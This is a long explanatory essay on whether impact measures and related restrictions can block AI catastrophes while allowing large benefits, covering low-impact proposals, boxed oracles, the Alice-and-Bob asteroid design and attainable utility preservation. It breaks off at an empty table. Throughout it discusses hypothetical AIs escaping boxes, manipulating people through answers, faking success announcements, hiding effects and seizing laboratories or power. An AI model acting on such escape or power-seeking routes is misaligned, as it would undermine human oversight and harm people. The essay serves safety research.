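# Can a restriction on an AI system block catastrophes yet permit highly consequential beneficial actions?

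## The problem: limiting what an AI system may change

A powerful AI system that pursues a slightly wrong goal could do enormous harm, and nobody yet knows how to write down a goal that includes everything people care about. AI safety researchers have therefore looked for restrictions (rules, penalties or design features) that would stop a system from causing catastrophe whatever its goal. Many of their proposals limit how much the system may change the world. But people want powerful AI partly for tasks that change the world a great deal, and a limit tight enough to prevent disasters may rule out those tasks too.

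Curing cancer is such a job. Suppose a capable system comes up with three plans for it.

One is a small trial. The system designs a drug, doctors give it to two hundred volunteers, most of them recover, and hardly anyone else notices.

Another example is a worldwide cure for cancer. Factories make the drug by the tonne, and within a few years nearly every patient on Earth receives it. Death rates fall, the population grows, cancer wards close, and pension funds have to pay retirees for decades longer than planned.

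The last is a replicator. The system releases an engineered microbe that destroys tumour cells in every body it enters. After ten years the microbe also starts to feed on healthy tissue, and it keeps copying itself until it has consumed all living things. No cancer remains, so the plan fully achieves the stated goal. The example is adapted from *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

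A catastrophe is an outcome that permanently destroys most of what people value or their ability to get it, and the replicator clearly qualifies. Usefulness is how much of the intended benefit a restricted system can still deliver, including benefits that change the world greatly. A system restricted to small trials would be safe but not very useful.

### Why limit change instead of listing harms

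The more powerful an AI system is, the more ways it has to do harm, and the more harms its goal must explicitly rule out. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of "Cure this person's cancer", a goal that could be met by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. The designer can add a clause against killing people, but then also needs clauses against imprisoning them and making them less happy or less free.

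The same thing happens with much weaker machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. Its designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the robot could do damage in many other ways, such as short-circuiting a socket or hitting the walls. A goal that mentions only the box gives everything else in the room zero weight, so the robot may do a lot of damage to move the box slightly faster.

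Arbital adds that a blacklist of forbidden effects fails once the system gains an ability the designer never thought of. Deciding which features of the world belong on the list also requires a full account of human values, which the designer lacks. The rule "change as little as possible" might have a simpler core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training. Arbital presents this as a hope and says that nobody knows how to state the core compactly.

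Amodei and colleagues link the amount of change to harm by arguing that the world already reflects human preferences to some degree, so a disruption is more likely to make things worse than better. That seems right for accidents, but a worldwide cancer cure would be deliberate, and the argument gives no reason to expect that it would change the world less than an accident would.

Taylor et al. (2016) illustrate the aim with the instruction "find a way to cure Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic". They thought a formal version of this instruction would remove many of the dangers people fear from advanced AI, but reported that simple attempts to formalise such goals usually turn out to reward behaviour nobody intended.

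### The basic terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that decides which laboratory experiment to run next. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose in every situation it might meet, such as "always test the most promising untried compound". A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. For the cancer task, a designer might use the share of the world's cancer cases that disappear. But a case also disappears when the patient dies, so this goal would be misspecified, meaning that the formal goal differs from what the designer had in mind.

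A side effect is a consequence of an action that is not part of the task, such as the broken vase or the closed cancer wards. Side effects can be good. In 2019 the researcher Alexander Turner put a question to colleagues under the title *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. One contributor pointed out that an agent which minimises its side effects will minimise the good ones along with the bad.

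Much of the technical work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to maximize the total. The Q-value of an action is the highest total future reward the agent can get after taking it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a laboratory has one sample of a rare tumour, and the agent earns reward by testing drugs on it. Neither freezing the sample nor throwing it away earns any immediate reward, but freezing it has a high Q-value because the agent can still test drugs on it later, while throwing it away has a Q-value near zero.

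An impact measure is a function that scores how much an action or plan changes the world or what an agent could achieve in it. A crude one might count how many of a thousand public statistics a plan shifts by more than one per cent. An impact measure is value-neutral if its definition uses no information about what people care about. A low-impact agent is an AI system designed to do its task while changing as little else as possible.

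Every such measure needs a baseline, a situation against which it compares an action's effects. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent which compares the present with the moment it started work has a reason to resist all change, including natural change and other people's actions. Comparing with a world in which the robot stands still works better, but a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely stop. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which the AI was never turned on. They imagine the start signal passing along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The world in which the AI stays off then has a small but real probability, so the AI can compare its own world with that one.

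A designer can use an impact score in two ways. A hard limit restricts the agent to plans whose impact stays within a set amount. A penalty allows any plan but lowers its overall score according to its impact. The first is like a cap on a factory's emissions, and the second is like a tax on them.

### The penalty and the separation condition

Armstrong and Levinstein write the penalty version as

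U = u − μR

Here u scores progress on the task, R scores impact, and the penalty strength μ sets how heavily impact counts against progress. The agent picks the plan with the highest U. They want u to have an upper bound that is not too hard to approach, since otherwise a large enough gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. R has no upper bound. Setting μ is itself a hard problem. Overman and Bayati (2026) still use this form in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, where they select an AI agent's actions by a task score minus a weighted penalty for departing from a cautious default.

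Whether any such scheme can do everything asked of it depends on how the impact scores fall. Take the hard limit, where the logic is simplest, and call the budget B. The limit admits every wanted plan only if B is at least as high as the largest R among the wanted plans. It blocks every catastrophe only if B is lower than the smallest R among the catastrophes. A budget that does both exists exactly when

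largest R of any wanted plan < smallest R of any catastrophe

This is the separation condition. It is demanding because a single catastrophe that scores no higher than the worldwide cure violates it. If the condition holds, a suitable budget exists, but a designer would still have to find the budget.

For the cancer plans, the condition can hold under one version of R and fail under another. One version counts changes over five years, and the other counts them over a century. The task score u is the share of cancer cases that disappear. The numbers below are invented.

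| Plan | u | R over five years | R over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worldwide cure | 0.9 | 40 | 60 |
| Replicator | 1 | 35 | 1,000 |

Over a century, both the budget and the penalty work. A budget of 100 allows the trial and the cure but blocks the replicator. With the penalty at μ = 0.01, the trial scores 0.009, the cure 0.3 and the replicator −9, so the agent chooses the cure.

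Over five years the replicator microbe only cures people, and it needs no factories, shipping or clinics, so it disturbs the world slightly less than the drug does. A budget of 40 now allows both plans, and the agent chooses the replicator for its higher task score. A budget of 37 is worse, since it blocks the cure and allows the replicator. A budget of 34 blocks both and leaves only the small trial. With a penalty instead, at μ = 0.05, the trial scores 0.005, the cure −1.1 and the replicator −0.75, so the agent again chooses the small trial. No value of μ can make it choose the cure, because the replicator has both a higher u and a lower R.

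Using the longer horizon, as the designer perhaps should have done, is also difficult, because nobody can forecast a century of consequences with much confidence and small differences grow. Another contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* observed that turning on any computer that does something important will change when people do things, whom they meet and which children they have. Over a long enough period, even the small trial changes who is alive. If R includes all of that, every plan gets an enormous score and the gap in the table's last column may close again.

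The measure has another weak point besides the horizon, because it can count the intended benefit as damage. Arbital describes an agent that cures cancer and then acts to keep the world's annual death statistics where they would have been without the cure. If R tracks deaths, killing as many people as the cure saves gives a lower impact score than only saving them.

A designer who is willing to give up the worldwide cure needs only one acceptable plan to score below every catastrophe, and the small trial does so in both columns. But Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the mere news that an AI had done something could spread and alter economic policy or the future of AI research, which would give even a small trial a large impact. Most of the dispute, however, is about benefits on the scale of the worldwide cure.

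### Where the question came from

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posed the problem in a 2012 post on the web forum LessWrong, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He started from the idea that if a superintelligent AI exists, its goal is the most important fact about the future. The goal of a reduced-impact AI should therefore matter little to the future. In the post's example, a "master" AI writes the code for a "disciple" that wanders around an open factory making paperclips. The master's utility rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat, with a penalty based on how much the likely futures with and without the disciple differ.

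The post was a request for help with the mathematics, and readers objected at once. One replied that an AI with such a penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its own butterfly effects and push the world back towards the course it would otherwise have taken. A huge penalty defined over the whole world seemed to this reader likely to produce an AI that exerts a great deal of power.

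In February 2013, in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong gave the AI a utility function and a separate penalty function, and left getting useful work out of it as the next step. His 2015 paper with Benjamin Levinstein took that step and included a long section on "high impact from low impact". Arbital also covered reduced impact, under the name "low impact". It said that critics had rejected most of Armstrong's early suggestions, but that the suggestions were still progress compared with having no ideas at all.

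*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, brought the question to mainstream machine learning. It listed side effects among five practical research problems and proposed studying them first in toy worlds, where an agent moves a block among vases it hasn't been told to avoid. Researchers have since applied the idea to ordinary software agents. *Ajar* (2026), a test of defences for such agents, weights each action a defence should refuse by whether its side effect can be undone and how far the effect reaches, so wrongly allowing a transfer of funds counts for more than wrongly allowing a look at a calendar.

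### Five positions

Armstrong and Levinstein would limit how much an AI changes overall, with specific exceptions for the benefits people want. Turner proposes penalising changes in the agent's power to achieve goals, reasoning that catastrophes tend to involve a gain in power and many useful tasks do not. Rohin Shah expects that a limit that uses no information about human values and prevents every catastrophe will leave the system unable to do much that is useful (quoted in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*). Paul Christiano thinks people will need AI to help steer a rapidly changing world, and doubts that the disasters would involve more impact than this help (quoted in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, the copy of the question on Turner's site). Advocates of mild optimisation would restrict how hard the agent searches, so that it settles for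 a good enough or typical plan instead of looking for the highest-scoring one.

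## The case for limiting overall change and leaving openings for chosen benefits

People find it much easier to describe a benefit they want than to list every harm they fear. "Make the asteroid miss the Earth" takes one line, and anyone can check afterwards whether it happened. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose blocking all change, good and bad, and then making an exception for the one benefit the designers can describe.

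Arbital's *Safe impact measure* gives a reason to hope that a limit on all change would be easier to specify than a limit on harm. "Impact on everything" is at least as large as "impact on everything people care about", so a low limit on the first also limits the second. The first may also be far simpler to compute. Aliens with quite different minds might well find a measure that humans would also regard as safe, though nobody would expect the same of their theory of ethics.

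The measure would still have to ignore trivial effects, since even a one-gram weight on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon.

### Two worlds, one with the AI and one without

X is the event that the start signal gets through the unstable gas and the AI runs. In not-X, the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The AI has low impact if the world given X is similar enough to the world given not-X. This comparison doesn't depend on how likely not-X is, so the designers can make not-X very unlikely and get to use their AI.

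Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a box so that people outside can't see whether it is running. If they could, they would talk about it and react to it, so the world where the AI is running would differ from the world where it isn't, whatever the AI did.

Both sets of probabilities are the AI's own predictions, so chaotic consequences it cannot foresee don't count towards its impact. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, changes his mind and tips the result. The AI could not have predicted this, so its estimate of each candidate's chance of winning is the same whether or not the AI is switched on, and the breakfast counts as low impact.

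What people would do after not-X is less clear. They would notice that the AI hadn't started and probably try again, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that if the designers would replace a failed AI with a similar one, and every AI of that kind would destroy the world, then the world ends either way and the first AI counts as having almost no impact. Waiting a few months before the second attempt doesn't obviously help, since both AIs could build a device that goes off later still.

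### Three ways to score the difference

A complete description of a world includes whether the AI ran, so every exact world has probability zero given either X or not-X. The first measure gets round this by sorting worlds into cells. The designers choose millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if all these variables have the same values in both. With V_w for the list of values in world w, the measure is

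R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X)|

R is the largest gap between any cell's probability with the AI and its probability without it. For example, two yes-or-no variables make four cells, and each might have probability 0.25 without the AI. If running the AI raises one cell's probability to 0.26 and lowers the others slightly, R is 0.01. If the AI would take control and set the value of both variables, one cell's probability rises to 1 and R is 0.75.

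The variables don't need careful definitions. "The Shanghai closing numbers" can be whatever signal comes down a particular wire, because the variables only have to make it hard for the AI to gain power without disturbing at least one of them. But the designers must leave out anything tied directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity use. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable as it pleased, so the measure has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

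R has a problem of scale that doesn't show up in the small example. A billion yes-or-no variables make 2 to the power of a billion cells, each with a minute probability. An AI could move the world into an entirely different set of cells, but if the new future were about as unpredictable as the old one, no single cell's probability would change much, and R would be close to zero. *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested in 2012 adding up the gaps over all cells. This avoids the problem but is too sensitive, because slight predictable shifts in a billion variables can push the sum close to its maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of their formula could work, but don't settle on one. They also want a penalty with no upper bound, but this R can't exceed 1.

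The second measure asks how much the news of X matters. Take a large set of utility functions, meant to cover roughly everything people might care about. One might count healthy coral reefs and another might count years of human life. Then

R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not-X)|

Here E is the expected value, u′ is any function in the set and S is any collection of further facts about the world. Including S reveals effects that cancel out on average. For example, a plan that helps farmers in wet years and ruins them in dry ones might look harmless overall, but its effects become visible once S includes the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself, or some other superintelligence, could choose the utility functions. That would make the measure less value-neutral than the first, and the designers would have to trust whatever chose the functions.

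The third measure is detectability. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace presumably had very little impact. In this measure, an ideal observer receives a random fraction ρ of all the data that will exist at some future time, say in fifty years, and compares two hypotheses, "the AI ran" and "the AI never ran". The measure uses the smallest ρ at which the observer can expect one hypothesis to fit the data more than ten times better than the other. A tiny sample would reveal an AI that had reorganised the planet, but the observer might need nearly all the data to detect one that had made a few extra paperclips. The real AI can't run this ideal observer, so it estimates what the observer would conclude. The paper sets R equal to ρ, which is backwards for U = u − μR, since a larger ρ means a smaller impact. Using 1/ρ would fix that.

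Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI: no back channels* (2013) presented an earlier version of this idea. A reader suggested that the AI could act without restraint for 49 years and spend the fiftieth putting everything back. Armstrong answered that it would have to recreate all the art and engineering people would have produced, make new humans with false memories, and catch up with light that had already left Earth. The reader then proposed that the AI could let a comet break up into a dust cloud, which would hide the Earth from the rest of the universe during that time. Armstrong had no ready answer, but liked the reader's idea of checking at sixty years as well as fifty.

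All three measures also rely on the AI to calculate its own penalty. If the AI rewrites the part of itself that makes predictions, or just changes how it prepares the inputs, R may no longer mean what the designers intended. Armstrong and Levinstein think an AI committed to low impact would take care to preserve that commitment, but they don't find the argument fully reassuring.

### Would the penalty itself make the AI act?

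Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, raised the objection that a penalised AI would use nanotechnology to cancel its own butterfly effects. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he gave an example in which someone asks a boxed AI a yes-or-no question. Seeing "yes" makes them sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

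Paul Christiano replied that the AI could not foresee any such thing. A hurricane depends on a great many small events, many of them random, and changing one leaves the probability of a hurricane almost unchanged. Since R uses the AI's predictions, the sneeze incurs no penalty and there is nothing to cancel.

That seems right about sneezes, but another reader replaced the sneeze with a consequence the AI could foresee. In this version, the answer "yes" proves a theorem that helps physicists develop a new way to produce energy. Refusing to answer would reveal how significant the answer was, so the AI can't avoid the problem by staying silent. It therefore has a reason to interfere exactly when its answer is valuable.

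Christiano's solution was to count only what happens outside the box during the next hour. Within that hour, people destroy everything in the box except a small store that holds the answer, which they read after the hour is up. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure still contributed to safety, since the safety seemed to come from using a short horizon, keeping the answer short and destroying the computer. Christiano said the measure was a way of formalising "stay in the box", and doubted that anyone could define low impact in a way that let an AI do more generally useful tasks.

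### Letting one message through

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if designers try to make the AI useful by lowering the penalty weight μ until it acts, the first setting at which it does could already be dangerous. They suggest keeping the penalty and exempting the AI's output from it.

In the 2013 version, a comet is heading for Earth. Governments have built a laser on the Moon that could vaporise it, but they lack the data to aim. The AI can send a message O containing the coordinates. Under an ordinary impact penalty this would be about the worst thing it could do, because it makes the difference between a ruined planet and a healthy one. The exemption changes the comparison. On one side is the world in which the AI sent these coordinates. On the other is a world in which the AI stayed off and random noise on the wire happened to type the same ones:

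R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | not-X, O)|

The laser destroys the comet in both worlds, so saving the Earth adds nothing to R. If the AI also copies itself onto another computer, that happens only in the first world, so R goes up. The AI may therefore change the world by any amount through the message, but hardly at all in any other way.

Noise almost never produces a sensible message. So, as another researcher, Daniel Dewey, pointed out, anyone who saw good coordinates and knew the start signal had failed would conclude that something else had started the AI, perhaps a cosmic ray. Armstrong therefore specified that the message in the second world came from the noise. A commenter thought this still left a gap, because the chance that noise produces a particular 100-byte message is about 1 in 10²⁴¹. Even "aliens manipulated the noise" or "this is a simulation" looks plausible by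 comparison, and an AI that thinks it is in a small simulation may not mind wrecking whatever lies outside it. The commenter suggested asking for one bit at a time.

The larger problem is that the exemption covers every message, good or bad. Suppose the AI sends the recipe for the cancer replicator. In the comparison world, noise produces the same recipe, people follow it and everyone dies. The two worlds match, so R is zero, as it would be for the safe drug's recipe. The separation condition therefore fails, because it requires the cure to score lower than the replicator.

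Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the exempted output can be very dangerous. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) add that most AIs built only to answer questions will have a motive to manipulate people through their answers. An AI has much less room to do this with a pair of coordinates than with an essay, but it still has some. One reader of the 2013 post imagined the AI aiming the laser so that a piece of the comet fell on a city. Another pointed out that some questions, such as how to build the laser, may have no answer short enough to be safe.

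Readers have asked why an ordinary sealed box with one wire coming out would not be enough. Such a box gets weaker as the AI gets cleverer, because the AI may find ways out that nobody thought of, such as sound or radio waves, whereas an AI whose own goal is to leave no trace should get better at doing so. This advantage does not extend to the message the AI sends out.

### Conditioning on success

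Armstrong and Levinstein's next design takes into account how the advice turns out. It first adds a second source of advice to the box, such as a chatbot, a person or a simple algorithm. This source answers if the AI stays off, so a sensible message no longer reveals that the AI ran. That change alone would only push the AI to imitate the second source perfectly, so R compares the two worlds given an announcement A, which people make later if the advice has worked.

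Armstrong (2015), in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, came up with a simple case. (A WBE is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain, which an earlier version had used as the second source.) Someone wants to know which of a thousand stocks will rise most over the coming year. If the AI is off, an algorithm picks one at random. A is the announcement, a year later, that the recommended stock beat all the others, so

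P(A | not-X) = 1/1000

R now compares the world in which the AI picked the winner with the world in which the random picker got lucky. These can be almost identical, so the AI incurs almost no penalty for picking the winner. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes something that could have happened anyway far more likely.

The example uses an announcement, A, because it is easier to define than getting rich. An AI with the goal "make A happen" might fake the announcement or force people to make it. But in the world without the AI, people announce success only when the stock has actually won, and the AI has to keep its world close to that one.

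In the cancer example, suppose researchers have a thousand candidate drugs, a few of which work, and A is the announcement that the patients recovered. The AI can pick a drug that works. If it picks one that cures people and kills them ten years later, the resulting world differs greatly from a typical world where a drug succeeded by luck, provided that most drugs that succeed by luck are harmless and R covers more than ten years. So R can distinguish the cure from the replicator here, which it could not do when the designers simply exempted the message.

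This design limits the AI to outcomes that might have happened without it. Choosing one option from a thousand conveys about ten bits of information, which is very useful if the options are good, but a random text generator has practically no chance of producing the structure of a new drug. Armstrong and Levinstein also want P(A | not-X) to be reasonably high for safety, since a very unusual comparison world would be a poor guide to what is normal. The design therefore suits choosing among options that people already have. In his post, Armstrong suggested letting internet users submit the options, which would widen the choice somewhat.

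Commenting on the same post, Christiano thought the machinery was more elaborate than it needed to be. In his alternative, people use the AI's output normally 96% of the time. The other 4% splits evenly among four tests:

- The AI doesn't run.
- The AI runs and people shred its output.
- An evaluator sees the AI's output, and people then shred it.
- An evaluator sees a human's output instead, and people then shred that.

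One penalty covers side effects and applies if an observer could tell the first test from the second. Another covers the message and applies if the evaluator could tell the third from the fourth. This permits free-form answers and doesn't need a human in a box. But strong penalties would also limit the AI to answers a human could have written, and Christiano was not optimistic about preventing side effects this way.

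### The asteroid laser

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a design that exempts nothing from the restriction. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser needs an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to deflect it. One AI, Alice, computes x, and another, Bob, computes y. Both AIs will almost certainly be turned on.

1. Alice's goal counts only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds, Alice aims to output the correct x-coordinate and to have a low impact.
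2. Without Bob's coordinate the laser misses and the asteroid hits, whatever Alice does. The correct x-coordinate therefore changes almost nothing, and Alice outputs it.
3. Bob's goal counts only worlds in which Alice is off, so Bob outputs the correct y-coordinate for the same reason.
4. In reality both are on, and the laser deflects the asteroid.

If Alice escaped and took over the world, that would change the worlds without Bob as well, so the penalty still applies.

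One reader worked out how to extend the trick to yes-or-no questions. The method uses an unimportant yes-or-no puzzle that AIs can solve and humans can't. Bob gives the answer to the puzzle. Alice answers the real question, but reverses her answer if the puzzle's answer is "yes". People learn no more from either output alone than they would from a coin flip, but they can combine the two to get the answer to the real question.

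Alice's goal gives no weight to worlds where Bob is on, so the design doesn't depend on fooling Alice, who can be nearly certain that Bob is on. Some readers had thought Alice would see through the arrangement and give a wrong coordinate. Another reader asked why two AIs are needed if one AI can already be made to act on an assumption it knows to be false. Armstrong replied that "deflect the asteroid without undue impact" is hard to define, whereas low impact and a false assumption are each easier to define, and combining them gets the wanted result without having to define that result directly.

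A more damaging objection is that Alice isn't penalized for harm that would come after the collision, because the asteroid is about to hit in every world that counts for her. A reader imagined her running a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, selling only to people who wouldn't ask for their money before the asteroid arrived. The asteroid then misses, and the investors are harmed after all. The replicator, with its ten-year delay, would escape the penalty for the same reason. This flaw is hard to fix because the design works only if Alice treats the asteroid's arrival as certain.

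Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different problem in a comment on Armstrong's 2017 post *Paper on reduced impact ideas*. If people have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can use a safe AI that only does mathematics instead of Alice and Bob. If they don't have one, the AI must work out the physics, and then "the correct x-coordinate" might be a number that affects the world through some mechanism nobody intended. A reply on the LessWrong copy of the post said that the asteroid only illustrated how two uncoordinated AIs can minimise impact. That is fair, but Kosoy's point applies to other uses too, because the design is safest for tasks that people understand well, and those are the tasks where they need it least.

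### When Alice meets Bob

Alice and Bob can compute coordinates in separate rooms, but most useful work would bring them into contact. If they are robots that walk up to the laser and aim it by hand, Alice will see Bob even though its goal counts only worlds in which Bob is off. Armstrong and Levinstein say their behaviour then becomes undefined. Armstrong's *The president didn't die* (2015) describes a similar case, in which an AI must assume that the US president has died, whatever the evidence. The AI has to explain any sign that the president is alive as part of a conspiracy. The more it investigates, the larger the conspiracy has to be, and its actions suit a world that doesn't exist.

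The paper suggests that Alice stay in its room and write the code for a subagent, another system that acts on Alice's behalf. Alice would work out concepts such as "don't take over the world" for the case where Bob is off, and the subagent would apply them in every case.

A rule can be harmless in one case and terrible in another. In *The president didn't die*, the vice president is a warmonger who would start a nuclear war on taking office. If the president dies on 1 April, the rules "launch a coup if the vice president takes over" and "launch a coup on 2 April" lead to the same action. If the president lives, the first rule does nothing and the second overthrows a peaceful government. Armstrong and Levinstein give a starker example, in which nothing happens if the other AI is off but a nuclear war starts if it is on, and this counts as low impact in every world Alice considers.

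The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the invented colour "grue" to show why banning such contrived concepts is hard. In Armstrong's version, a grue object is green at certain times, say by day, and blue at others, say by night. A bleen object is the reverse. Grue looks like an artificial mixture of two real colours, but someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue by day and bleen by night", which is just as clumsy, so the form of a definition doesn't reveal which concept is natural.

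Armstrong's *Green emeralds, grue diamonds* (2015) looks at the evidence people get instead. They can tell that an object is green without knowing the time, but they can't tell that it has the colour grue things have right now. Armstrong's *Grue, bleen and natural categories* (2015) turns this into a test. For a category Z and an event X, compute

P(X and Z) × P(not-X and not-Z) / (P(X and not-Z) × P(not-X and Z))

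for each piece of evidence that might come in. If Z is natural, the ratio stays the same. (Armstrong uses its logarithm and asks for zero variance, which comes to the same thing.)

Let X be "it is day", and suppose day and night are equally likely, as are green and blue. The ratio starts at 1 for both "green" and "currently grue". Then someone sees the object in a lit cellar with no clock and becomes 90% sure it is green. For "green", the ratio is (0.45 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.45), which is still 1. For "currently grue", it is (0.45 × 0.45) / (0.05 × 0.05), which is 81. The test detects grue, and it should detect many contrived definitions of low impact in the same way.

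Armstrong had doubts about it. Real evidence is messy, so the ratio never stays exactly constant, and he found no principled way to decide how much variation to allow. What counts as natural also depends on the world. A powerful AI could smash the clocks, hide everything in boxes and put bleen detectors everywhere, and bleen would then count as natural.

Armstrong's *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015) applies the test to the robots. Alice must write its robot's goals in natural categories whose probabilities differ by less than a factor of 100 between the worlds with Bob and the worlds without. "Bob's robot is standing here" fails this condition because it is likely in the worlds with Bob and almost impossible in the others, so Alice's robot has no reason to change its behaviour when it meets Bob's. The laser makes a collision about ten times less likely,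 which is within the limit.

But the same limit would let a nuclear war become up to a hundred times more likely. In the comments, Armstrong tried reducing the factor to 2 and making an exception for an announcement that the asteroid had missed, which brings back conditioning on success. He also wrote there that one of the problems "might be the fatal flaw". Seven years later, he was still working on how to carry concepts into new situations, which he discussed on the AI safety research podcast AXRP in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

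## The case for limiting an agent's power instead of its effects

A worldwide cure for cancer and an AI takeover would both change the world enormously, but only the takeover would necessarily leave the AI in control. Turner's proposal builds on this difference. If catastrophes come from an AI gaining power at other people's expense, and large benefits don't require it to do so, then a limit on power could meet the separation condition even though a limit on change does not.

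Power here means the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. Money, computers and staying switched on all add to an agent's power because they help with almost any goal. In Turner's example, someone builds a settlement, and a rival takes it, fortifies it and hires guards. The land is still there, but the builder can no longer do much with it.

Turner defines a catastrophe in the same terms, as something that destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants. An objective catastrophe does this to many kinds of agents. An asteroid strike, for instance, would be bad for people, for trout and for a machine that builds red cubes. A loss that people could recover from would not count, however large.

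### Why catastrophes might require power

Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture is that when an AI's goal differs from what people want, the best policies for that goal tend to cause catastrophe because power helps the AI achieve its goal.

An AI that makes paperclips can make more of them with more steel and electricity, and with more time before anyone switches it off. At first it may find resources that nobody is using, but after that it has to take them from someone, even though it has nothing against people. Giving everyone the same goal wouldn't necessarily help, since two agents that each want to drink as much coffee as possible will compete for the coffee.

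The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people can still do reasonably well as long as they keep control over the future. Turner accepts that human values are complicated, but thinks people with enough energy, time and resources can repair most of what goes wrong. The second is that an AI would realistically take this control away only to gain power for its own goal. An AI whose goal was to hurt people would be an exception.

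If both claims are right, designers could make an AI much safer without correcting its goal. They would only have to penalize the AI for gaining power, with a penalty large enough to outweigh the benefit. The AI might still cause harm, but only on a small scale.

However, the conjecture describes only a tendency, and removing one motive for catastrophe leaves any others in place. Turner mentions an AI that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war. The conjecture also covers only a single AI, not the risks of many people deploying similar ones.

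Designers would then need a way to measure power. Turner wants any impact measure to match people's intuitive sense of impact, have no easy workarounds and not fail in very strange ways. Turner also wants it to be value-neutral. Designers need an impact measure mainly in case they fail to teach the AI human values, and a measure that depended on that teaching could fail too.

### Relative reachability

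A forerunner of Turner's measure tracks which situations the agent can still bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that breaks a vase to save time with one that must break eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a mistake.

The reachability of a state is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a number no greater than 1. If there is no route, reachability is zero. (Where chance plays a part, the measure uses the expected value under the best policy.) Impact is the average loss of reachability over all N possible states:

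R = (1/N) × Σ max(reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state, 0)

Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, and γ = 1. At the start, the agent can reach all eight possible arrangements. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so R is 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can reach only one, so R is 0.875. Earlier methods based the penalty on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so they gave the maximum penalty in both cases. An agent that had broken one vase then had no reason to spare the others.

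The robot's reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but saving a few seconds doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

Relative reachability still reflects the scale of damage poorly. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to R, and breaking the other ninety-nine adds less than 0.5 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps using human feedback, but then the measure would no longer be value-neutral. The exact version also compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in toy worlds.

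Relative reachability handles the cancer plans better than a count of changed statistics does. The replicator would put every state that contains living things out of reach, while the worldwide cure would close off far fewer states, since people could in principle stop taking the drug. But the measure counts any gain in reachable states as zero, including the gain an AI could make by seizing every laboratory on Earth.

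### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals and count changes in both directions. Their method, AUP, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it keeps track of how well it could. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the Q-value of action a in state s for auxiliary goal i, then

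R(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

The numerator adds up how much the action changes each Q-value, compared with doing nothing at that moment. The denominator scales the result so that it doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. For each action, the agent receives its task reward minus μR. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret μ as the designers' belief about how badly they may have specified the task.

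"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" defines conservative agency as pursuing the main goal while preserving the ability to pursue others. It treats design as a repeated game in which people write a reward, watch what the agent does and then correct the reward. A correction can redirect a factory robot that went to the wrong place, but it can't restore expensive equipment the robot broke. The designers don't know the right goal in advance, but most things that would make it unattainable would interfere with many other goals too. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue even randomly chosen auxiliary goals might therefore keep the right goal attainable, and it did in small grid worlds.

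As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI runs a cancer laboratory and has two auxiliary goals, growing bacteria and sequencing DNA from a rare tumour. A hospital administrator has briefly left a terminal unlocked, and the AI could use it to take over all the other laboratories. Let μ be 1.

| Action | Task reward | Q, bacteria | Q, DNA | R | Total | Total if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
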